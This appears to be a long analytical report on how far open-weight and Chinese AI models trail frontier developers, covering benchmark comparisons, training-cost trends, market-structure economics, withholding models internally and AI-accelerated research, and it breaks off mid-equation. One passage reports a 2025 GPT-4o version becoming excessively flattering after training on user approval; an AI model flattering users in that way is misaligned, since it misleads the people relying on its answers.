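The gap in points shrank rapidly in 2024, widened in 2025 and narrowed again in July 2026. SCSP, a policy organisation, estimated the American lead from Epoch's chart by eye, at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. SCSP later compared Claude Fable 5, at 163, with Kimi K3, at 158, a gap of 5 points. Epoch revises its scores as new results come in, and one version of its table lists Fable 5 at 161.

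If the frontier rises 14 points a year, gaps of 3, 9 and 5 points correspond to lags of about 3, 8 and 4 months. By the same conversion, the 26-point gap of 2023 would be a 22-month lag, but the longest lag Epoch measured between Chinese and American models was 14 months. The conversion overstated the lag because it assumes steady progress, and GPT-4 had raised the frontier suddenly.

Measurements taken just after a follower's release make the lag look short. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The followers' lag then grows by a day every day until one of them releases something better. Epoch's averages, which smooth out this effect, show the open-weight lag going from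 three months to four, and from 7 points to 8. But the margin of error on the 8-point figure runs from 7 to 11, so the lag may not have widened.

Followers may be catching up in cybersecurity. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to five months on narrow security tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Its overall cybersecurity range was four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), close to Epoch's October figure of six to seven months.

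The gap in ability can grow even if followers stay the same number of months behind. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so a model six months behind now trails by nearly twice as much on that index. The newsletter writer thezvi also wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", and guessed that K3 was about six months behind.

### Do the tests flatter followers?

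The same model can look almost level on one set of tests and many months behind on another.

| Model | Lag on the more favourable tests | Lag on the less favourable tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months (tests DeepSeek chose) | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (Artificial Analysis) | 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months (Artificial Analysis) | 4.4–5.3 months (provisional Epoch score) |

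The GLM-5.2 figure in the middle column comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and the Kimi K3 figure comes from scaling01. At the time, agentic and short coding tasks made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, which favoured K3. Moonshot's own results have a similar slant. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests, but they included no cybersecurity and little hard mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

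Forecasts also depend on the choice of index. If the trends in scaling01's analysis continue, Chinese models will pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

CAISI estimates ability in much the same way as Epoch. It assumes that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then rescales θ so that each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

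The two models were much closer on well-known public tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, requires models to rewrite a program in another language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests. This could mean that Chinese developers train their models too closely on public tests. Epoch AI suspects open-weight developers in general of doing this.

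But OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini also did far better on the public test, with 73 per cent against 41. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. It may depend more on getting many steps right in a row, where weaker models tend to fail.

CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But it gave equal weight to five subjects, even though two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, had only one test each for V4 Pro. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on both, and CAISI had to estimate the cybersecurity score from part of the test. A different weighting could easily shorten the eight-month lag.

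Seemingly minor test rules can also make followers look worse than they are. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 50 tasks that involved turning a report about a cyberattack into a working rule for detecting it. The test normally allows 70 messages per task and gives no credit to a model that runs out. DeepSeek's V4 Flash ran out on 12 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when the limit was raised. With the higher limit, the small GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at a cost of $2, Kimi K3 scored 0.72 at $32 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. These differences are too small to rank the three models, and the test left out Claude Fable 5. But the results show that the best open-weight models have no measurable lag on some useful work.

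Kimi K3 was clearly behind on cyberattack tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. A single figure for the lag therefore hides a lot of variation between tasks, and followers seem to be furthest behind on the hardest ones.

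All these estimates date a frontier model from its release, although its developer may have been using it for months. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Followers also test their models before release, but scaling01 thinks American developers test for longer, perhaps by a month. If so, the true lag is slightly longer than these estimates.

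### Why followers can catch up without copying

Followers would eventually reach any fixed level of ability even if they learned nothing from the leaders' models, because better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of training. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

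At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $500 million in eight months, $250 million in sixteen and $125 million in two years. The two-year cost would be about $36 million if costs halved every 5 months and about $305 million if they halved every 14. These figures count only savings from better algorithms. If a dollar also buys twice as much computation every two and a half years, roughly the long-run pace for graphics chips, the cost halves about every 6.3 months and falls to about $70 million in two years.

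Epoch's estimates of training computation allow a rough check. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, and DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train V3. V3 came out 21 months later and scored 7 points higher. Training computation therefore fell by a factor of 6.4, equivalent to halving every eight months.

Other pairs of models don't fit the trend. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the computation, only three months after Sonnet's release. The computation estimates are rough, but the trend would have saved only about 23 per cent in that time, which is too little to explain the difference. DeepSeek may have had a more economical design, distillation may have helped, and public tests may have overstated R1's ability.

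The price of using a model has fallen much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. Part of that probably comes from developers distilling large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. This helps customers at once but doesn't make the large model any cheaper to train.

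Leaders can also use the same methods to cut their prices. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with its cost ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a good home computer now match the frontier models of a year ago or less.

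### Why the leader gains from the same efficiency

Cheaper training also lets the richest developer build something better. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of ability, from a performance effect, where every developer gets more ability for the same money. In the example above, a follower with $125 million can build today's $1 billion model in two years, but by then $1 billion will buy a model that would cost $8 billion today. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the biggest spenders will probably still reach new abilities first, even as older abilities spread.

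The performance effect may be stronger than this example suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important improvements save a greater share of the computation in larger training runs. The biggest of these was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a small developer gains less than the average rate implies.

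These effects give a simple formula for the lag when each developer's budget stays the same and followers learn nothing from leaders:

Lag = 8 months × log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget)

A follower with an eighth of the leader's budget would be three halvings, or 24 months, behind. Followers would have to spend about 50 to 70 per cent as much as leaders to be only four to eight months behind, as they were in 2026. Epoch's figures suggest that Chinese developers often use a much smaller fraction of the computation that leaders use, so they probably also save a lot of time by learning from leaders. The tests may also make them look closer than they are.

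A follower with an eighth of the leader's budget catches up in 24 months if both budgets stay fixed, but in 12 months if both double every eight months, because its own budget rises as the cost of catching up falls. If only the leader's budget doubles, the follower takes 24 months to match the initial frontier and a month longer to match the frontier of each later month.

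## How many firms can pay to stay at the frontier?

A leader can keep raising its budget only while customers or investors supply the money. In 2025 customers paid for less than half of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported its first operating profit, so customers can evidently support at least one very expensive developer. How many they can support at once is less clear, because each extra leader takes business from the others and must pay for much of the same research again.

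### What leading costs

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, well above the hundreds of millions of dollars given in the *International AI Safety Report*. Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, expects the computation in each run to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. He expects the cost of each operation to fall by only 10 to 25 per cent a year, because memory chips have become scarce. The cost of a run would then roughly double each year, reaching $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030.

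Final training runs are a small part of what a leading developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models it did not release.

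If followers could skip the experiments by learning from leaders, final training runs should take a larger share of their budgets. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, but MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. These shares are therefore weak evidence about copying, and the amounts spent are more informative. In roughly the following year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million, which is 3 and 4 per cent of OpenAI's figure.

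Revenue has grown along with these costs:

| Developer and period | Revenue | Computing for research and training | Computing to serve customers | All costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | $34 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 (December projection) | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion, including serving customers | Included at left | About $14.7 billion, before pay in shares |

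The figures for OpenAI's revenue and total costs come from accounts leaked to a journalist, as reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The computing figures are rougher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. It also reports that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If the even split continued, OpenAI's research computing would cost about $25 billion in 2026.

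Epoch AI's breakdown for Anthropic in 2025 leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the year. The projected loss was $5.2 billion, but the projection left out some costs, such as depreciation.

Anthropic's finances then improved very quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the half-year computing bill from Anthropic's October prospectus for a planned share sale. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) shows that each dollar spent on computing brought in less than 70 cents of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 after September 2025.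 Anthropic's operating margin was still thin, at about 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, excluding pay in shares and some other charges.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns now. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70 per cent of which Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts $750 billion, including as much as $150 billion from deals that Anthropic hasn't finished negotiating. Such deals may explain why the totals differ.

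Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for all this. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from about 147 per cent to 45 per cent. A developer that can't cancel its contracts also loses most of the advantage that renting computers gives it over a chipmaker with its own factory.

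### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, the condition is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose developing a model costs F and supplying each million tokens costs c. If customers use Q million tokens, one firm spends F + cQ to serve them all. Two firms that divide the same customers spend 2F + cQ, because both have to develop a model. If the two models are interchangeable, one firm can serve the market for less than two can, however large the market becomes.

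The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this cost structure, and describe a feedback loop in which a popular model collects data from its users, gets better and attracts more users. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) is more cautious. It finds economies of scale, and economies of scope (savings from using one model for many products), that "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future".

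Korinek and Vipra concluded that anyone willing to spend enough could still challenge the leaders. When they circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, go further and reject the natural-monopoly argument, starting with the size of the market. They estimate that a developer that spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering customers can take in more than $10 billion. On those numbers, a second developer raises the industry's total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, a modest price for competition.

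This calculation leaves out most of the cost of research. In 2025, OpenAI's costs were about $8 billion for research computing and $8 billion for serving customers. If a second developer matched that research and the two split the same market, the total would rise from $16 billion to $24 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leaders' losses mainly to investment in research and growth, and they are probably right that individual models often repay their own training. But a leader that stops making that investment soon falls behind, so the research belongs in the fixed cost.

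Their argument relies more on fast followers. They imagine a nineteenth-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A second company could soon build a competing line for a small part of what the first had cost, so the first company's monopoly would be brief. They also point out that each further gain in a model's performance takes a much larger increase in computation, so it is fairly cheap to be nearly as good as the leader.

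These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could monopolise AI as a whole, but weaker reasons to expect many developers at the frontier, because the leader benefits from the same fall in costs. Goldstein and Salib themselves count roughly four companies at the frontier. They think that number may be close to ideal, since the leader earns temporary profits as a reward for innovating and followers soon compete those profits away.

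Goldstein and Salib's case against the data loop is stronger. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, to which ordinary users' conversations contribute little. Too much training on users' approval can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that usage data could matter again if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's by guiding people through real work. A developer with thousands of business customers may also know better which tasks are worth training models on.

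Neither side's cost comparison settles how many firms will survive. The textbook condition shows that a second firm duplicates costs, but whether that firm fails depends on prices. Korinek and Vipra thought competition in 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price only just covers running costs. Two such sellers would never recover what they had spent on development, so only one could last. In 2026 Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on computing, and part of that dollar paid for research, so its prices were well above running costs.

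### Do leaders control what newcomers need?

A newcomer needs more than a good model to make money. To profit from an innovation, a firm also needs complementary assets, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that when an idea is easy to copy, the profits tend to go to whoever controls these assets.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's argument to AI. They doubt that patents and secrecy will keep rivals out for long, but expect control of complementary assets to produce "a highly concentrated market structure". They list six such assets: computing power for training, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and data from users. Newcomers would mostly build applications on top of the leaders' models, much as small companies sell apps through smartphone makers'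 app stores. In medicine, they cite synthetic insulin, a market Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than twenty years after important patents expired.

The history of AI so far does not fit this view well. In 2017 Google had the computers, the money and the transformer, which its own researchers had just invented, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Epoch AI notes that both still own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. Other companies could rent some too. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably account for less than half.

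Renting is expensive, though. Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and a major investor. Teece's argument seems to be a better guide to who gets the money than to how many developers there will be. Some owners of computers may even prefer collecting rent to competing. According to Matsuoka, SpaceX, which owns xAI, has leased an entire data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month.

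Matsuoka also estimates that a company buying new computing capacity in 2026 has costs 3.2 times those of a company running old Nvidia H100 chips it has already paid off. For each token a model writes, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so the cost of an answer depends mostly on how cheaply the chip can move data. Matsuoka therefore compares the cost per petabyte (a million gigabytes) moved. The new buyer pays about 17.4 cents, which includes the purchase price of chips at a time when memory is unusually expensive. The company with paid-off chips spends about 5.4 cents, mainly on electricity and upkeep. The estimated ratio falls to about 1.9 for chips bought in 2027, then rises to 3 or more by 2029 as companies finish paying off newer chips.

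The estimate compares one company's full cost with another's running cost. The established owner also had to buy its chips, but it has finished paying for them. It can shut out a newcomer only by cutting prices below 17.4 cents, and that works only if old chips can serve most customers. When the stock of chips grows quickly, they can't. If the stock doubled every year, chips at least four years old would make up only a sixteenth of the total. Newer chips would then have to serve most of the demand, and prices would have to cover the full cost of those chips. A fall in demand would change this, because old chips could then serve much more of the market.

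Old chips are also poorly suited to the largest models. Matsuoka calculates that a model the size of GLM-5.2 needs about ten H100s but only three of a newer type, because the newer chips have more memory. His 3.2-fold estimate also covers running models, not training them, and applies to companies that buy chips. A new developer that rents would pay the market rate, as Anthropic does. The estimate is therefore a serious warning to anyone planning a new data centre, but a poor measure of how hard it is to become a frontier developer.

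### Why a larger market may not bring more leaders

The number of leading AI developers may not grow as people spend more on AI. A large town can support more bakeries than a small one because an oven costs about the same in both. But the economist John Sutton showed that a larger market doesn't necessarily support more firms when they compete by raising their fixed costs.

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries across six countries. In industries such as salt and sugar, where buyers care little about brands, larger markets could support many more firms. In heavily advertised industries such as breakfast cereals, even the largest markets stayed concentrated. A bigger market made advertising more worthwhile, so the leading firms spent more on it, and a newcomer had to match them. Sutton later extended the argument to research spending.

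A simple version of his model shows why market size can drop out altogether. Suppose N equal firms share a market in which customers spend M, and each firm earns M/N² above its running costs. Quality here means what a product is worth to a customer, and improving it by 1 per cent raises a firm's sunk cost F by γ per cent. Two conditions then have to hold:

- Firms enter until earnings only just cover the sunk cost, so F = M/N².
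- Each firm improves its product until a further improvement would cost as much as it brings in, so γF = 2M(N − 1)²/N³.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives:

γ = 2(N − 1)² / N

M has cancelled out, so if customers spend twice as much, each firm spends twice as much on quality and the number of firms stays the same. The number depends instead on how steeply costs rise. If a model worth twice as much costs four times as much to develop, γ is 2 and there is room for two firms. At 64 times the cost, γ is 6 and there is room for four. At a thousand times the cost, γ is about 10 and there is room for six. Steeply rising costs leave room for more firms because getting far ahead of the others isn't worth the expense.

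Goldstein and Salib say that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computation. If it takes a thousand times more, that would correspond to six leaders. But value to customers can rise much faster than test scores, because a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually completes them. In that case γ is lower and there is room for fewer firms.

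Sutton's result also requires that quality come mainly from sunk spending. AI only partly meets this condition, because a developer can also improve an answer by computing for longer, which adds to running costs. A developer with a smaller research budget might make up some of its disadvantage this way, at least for customers willing to pay for the extra computing.

The spending figures partly support Sutton's theory. OpenAI's computing budget has tripled in a year while its market has grown. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than its computing costs, which by itself would suggest room for more leaders. But Anthropic responded to rising demand by signing contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, as Sutton's theory would predict.

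The theory also poses a problem for a scenario that Goldstein and Salib sketch for 2045, in which four leading companies each have $10 trillion of annual revenue and profit margins of about 1 per cent. Each would make $100 billion a year in profit, enough to pay more than twice for the most expensive training run that Matsuoka forecasts for 2030. But if a larger market leads rivals to spend more on each model, leading in 2045 could cost far more than anything in his forecast.

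### A model of leaders and followers

The following model is an illustration. It uses round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI companies.

Suppose n companies sell equally good models for one generation, meaning the period before something better replaces them. Over that period each company earns this much above its running costs:

S / (n + 1)²

S measures the size of the market. With n companies, each would earn S/(n + 1)², which is the standard result when companies choose how much to supply and demand falls linearly with price. One company would earn S/4, two would earn S/9 each, and four would earn S/25 each. Earnings per company fall quickly because extra sellers both divide the customers and push prices down. Becoming a leader costs F, which covers all the research and training for that generation.

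Suppose S is 25F and there is no copying. With four leaders, each earns 25F/25, or F, and just breaks even. If a fifth entered, each would earn only 25F/36, or about 0.69F, so the fifth stays out and the market has four leaders.

Now suppose that any company can copy a leading model for 0.1F once half the generation has passed, and that only leaders sell before then. Call the number of leaders L and the total number of sellers after copying N. Each seller earns half of 25F/(N + 1)² in the second half, and followers keep entering while this is at least the cost of a copy:

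12.5F / (N + 1)² ≥ 0.1F

This means (N + 1)² can be at most 125, so N is 10. With ten sellers, each earns about 0.103F in the second half, slightly more than a copy costs.

A leader earns that amount too, along with its share of the first half, when it competes only with other leaders. Leaders enter as long as:

12.5F / (L + 1)² + 0.103F ≥ F

With two leaders, each earns 1.39F in the first half and 1.49F altogether, a comfortable profit. With three, each earns 0.78F in the first half and 0.88F altogether, a loss. The market can therefore support only two leaders, and the other eight sellers are followers. Copying has raised the number of sellers from four to ten and reduced the number of leaders from four to two.

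A larger market can restore the leaders lost to copying. If S is 50F, followers enter until N is 14. Each of four leaders earns F in the first half and 0.11F in the second, while a fifth would reduce each leader's total to about 0.81F, less than the cost of leading. The market therefore supports four leaders and ten followers, compared with six leaders if there were no copying. This assumes that the cost of leading, F, stays the same. If rivals respond to the larger market as Sutton expects and F doubles too, S is again 25 times F and the market returns to two leaders and eight followers.

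The outcome also depends on how much a copy costs and when it becomes possible. With S at 25F:

| Cost of a copy | When copying becomes possible | Leaders | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | Never | 4 | 0 |
| 0.3F | Halfway through | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1F | Halfway through | 2 | 8 |
| 0.01F | Halfway through | 2 | 32 |
| 0.1F | Three-quarters of the way through | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1F | A quarter of the way through | 1 | 11 |
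| 0.1F | A tenth of the way through | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the price of a copy from 0.1F to 0.01F adds 24 followers and removes no leaders. At 0.1F, leaders already earn nearly all their money before the copies appear, so cheaper copies can't take much more from them. The timing of copying matters much more. If copying becomes possible before about 14 per cent of the generation has passed, even a single leader can't recover its costs, so nobody builds the model and followers have nothing to copy.

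If a generation lasts a year, the halfway point is a lag of six months, in the middle of the four to eight months that most estimates gave in 2026. A copying cost of 0.1F may be too low, since an experienced developer probably spends 15 to 50 per cent as much as a leader. The row with 0.3F is therefore at least as realistic. It has three leaders, but this isn't evidence for the model, because nobody knows how large S is compared with F.

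### What the model leaves out

In the economic model, each generation faces no competition from earlier ones. In reality, a new AI model competes with copies of the previous one, which sell for little more than they cost to run, so customers will pay extra only for the improvement. If this cuts S from 25F to 15F, and copies again cost 0.1F and arrive halfway, there is room for one leader and six followers. The effect is smaller where the old AI model is a poor substitute for the new one, as it may be for long tasks.

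Leading may also be worth more than one generation's sales. The research behind one generation usually helps with the next, and a developer that drops out for a generation may struggle to return, as many chipmakers did. A company might therefore accept a loss on one generation to keep its chance of profiting from later ones, which would allow more leaders than the model predicts.

The model also treats all products as interchangeable. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or find one model better at programming and another at mathematics, and may be happy to pay for both. If each developer had its own loyal customers and could charge them a monopoly price, the developers would share S/4 among them. With S at 25F and no copying, there would then be room for six leaders instead of four. At the other extreme, if models were identical and sellers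 competed only on price, there would be room for one. Anthropic's margins suggest that the market is some way from that extreme.

In practice, investors make the largest difference to how many firms can stay at the frontier. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on its operations in 2025 and remained there. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, and Tully says the planned share sale could bring in about $100 billion more. With reserves like these, a developer could survive several generations of models in which revenue from customers didn't cover the cost of leading. The current number of frontier developers may therefore reflect what investors hope to earn later, and could fall if they lost patience.

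A government could also pay for a leader that the market would not support. In the example with two leaders and eight followers, a third leader would fall short by about 12 per cent of F, so the subsidy needn't be large. But its entry would also cut the other two leaders' earnings to 0.88F. Unless they had backers of their own, one of them would have reason to drop out before the next generation, and the subsidy would have replaced a leader instead of adding one. Governments paid for Airbus's early losses for decades, and the number of leading makers of large airliners still fell from three to two.

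## What could make catching up harder or easier?

Followers have stayed only four to eight months behind the leaders, partly because they can use the models they are trying to match. Once a leader puts a new model on sale, rivals can test it, see what is now possible and train on its answers. Keeping up would be much harder if the leaders stopped selling their best models, which some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to do.

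### What if the best models stay inside the companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. One unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. People in and around both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many employees no longer believe that anyone can safely release the strongest ones. Keeping those models internal would also prevent followers from training on their outputs.

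Rivals can still learn from a model that its developer keeps internal. The Riemann proof shows them that a model can reason at that level, and labs that followed OpenAI's o1 gained a lot just from knowing that its method worked. Leaders also train their smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. If they sell the smaller models, followers can copy some of the withheld ability from those.

A follower also needs only one good model to train on. If Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their best models while Google kept selling its own, followers could train on Google's. Withholding therefore protects a lead much better if all the leading developers do it, but each would be tempted to sell while the others held back.

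Lost sales could be very costly. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Customers would keep paying for its existing models at first, but followers would match those models in about six months, and another leader might offer something better sooner. If Anthropic then lost half its revenue, it would lose about $34 billion a year, roughly what it took in during the first nine months of 2026.

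A developer that withheld its models would also give up revenue growth. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. That revenue pays for computing, and Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts. A developer with commitments like these could probably withhold a model for some months, but not every new model for years.

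Some insiders favour a compromise in which developers keep their frontier models in-house and sell products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics or office work. A drug company, for example, might buy a list of promising molecules without querying the model that found them. The developer would still earn some revenue, and a follower could collect examples only of the tasks the product performs.

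If developers routinely withheld models from release, the published lags would understate the true lags even more, because they count from a model's release. There might be as many followers close to the best released models as before, but fewer close to the best models overall.

### How much does AI speed up the leader's research?

A developer can use a withheld model to help build the next one, and Anthropic seems to be gaining a lot this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers.

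The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

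*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals could use its methods if they knew them.

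People who look only at released models may miss part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.)

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a developer's overall pace requires speeding up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose larger training runs and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. If training runs grow no faster than before, better methods have to contribute three units a year to raise the total from two to four.

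Finding better methods takes both research work and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, a simple model is:

Pace of new methods ∝ √(research work × computing for experiments)

Tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes nine times as much research work. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers make the easier discoveries first. The figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

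The same formula suggests that AI assistance won't make up for a shortage of chips. Z.ai spent about 4 per cent as much on research computing as OpenAI. Even if AI gave Z.ai as much research work as a leader gets, the company would find new methods only a fifth as fast, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. It would have to learn the rest from others.

### What happens to the gap if the leader's pace doubles?

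If the leader's pace doubles and followers stay six months behind, the gap in ability doubles. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month lag means a gap of 7 points. At twice that pace, it means a gap of 14 points, about two-thirds of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out 14 months apart.

A steady lag also means that followers have doubled their own pace. If they keep improving at 14 points a year while the leader moves to 28, they fall further behind in months as well as in points:

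| Time since the leader's pace doubled | Followers also double their pace, six months later | Followers keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 points, 6 months | 7 points, 6 months |
| 6 months | 14 points, 6 months | 14 points, 6 months |
| 1 year | 14 points, 6 months | 21 points, 9 months |
| 2 years | 14 points, 6 months | 35 points, 15 months |

The two cases look identical for the first six months, because followers are still reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up. If Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, followers that kept their old pace should have fallen visibly behind by late 2026. Kimi K3 was only four or five months behind in July, which suggests that the best followers have sped up too. But that comparison used released models, and METR's evidence includes models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

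### Would the lead keep growing?

A lead could become permanent if being ahead helps a developer move further ahead faster than copying pulls it back. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates this for two competing economies. Leaving out shortages of hardware and any temporary head start, the core of the model is two equations:

Yearly change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

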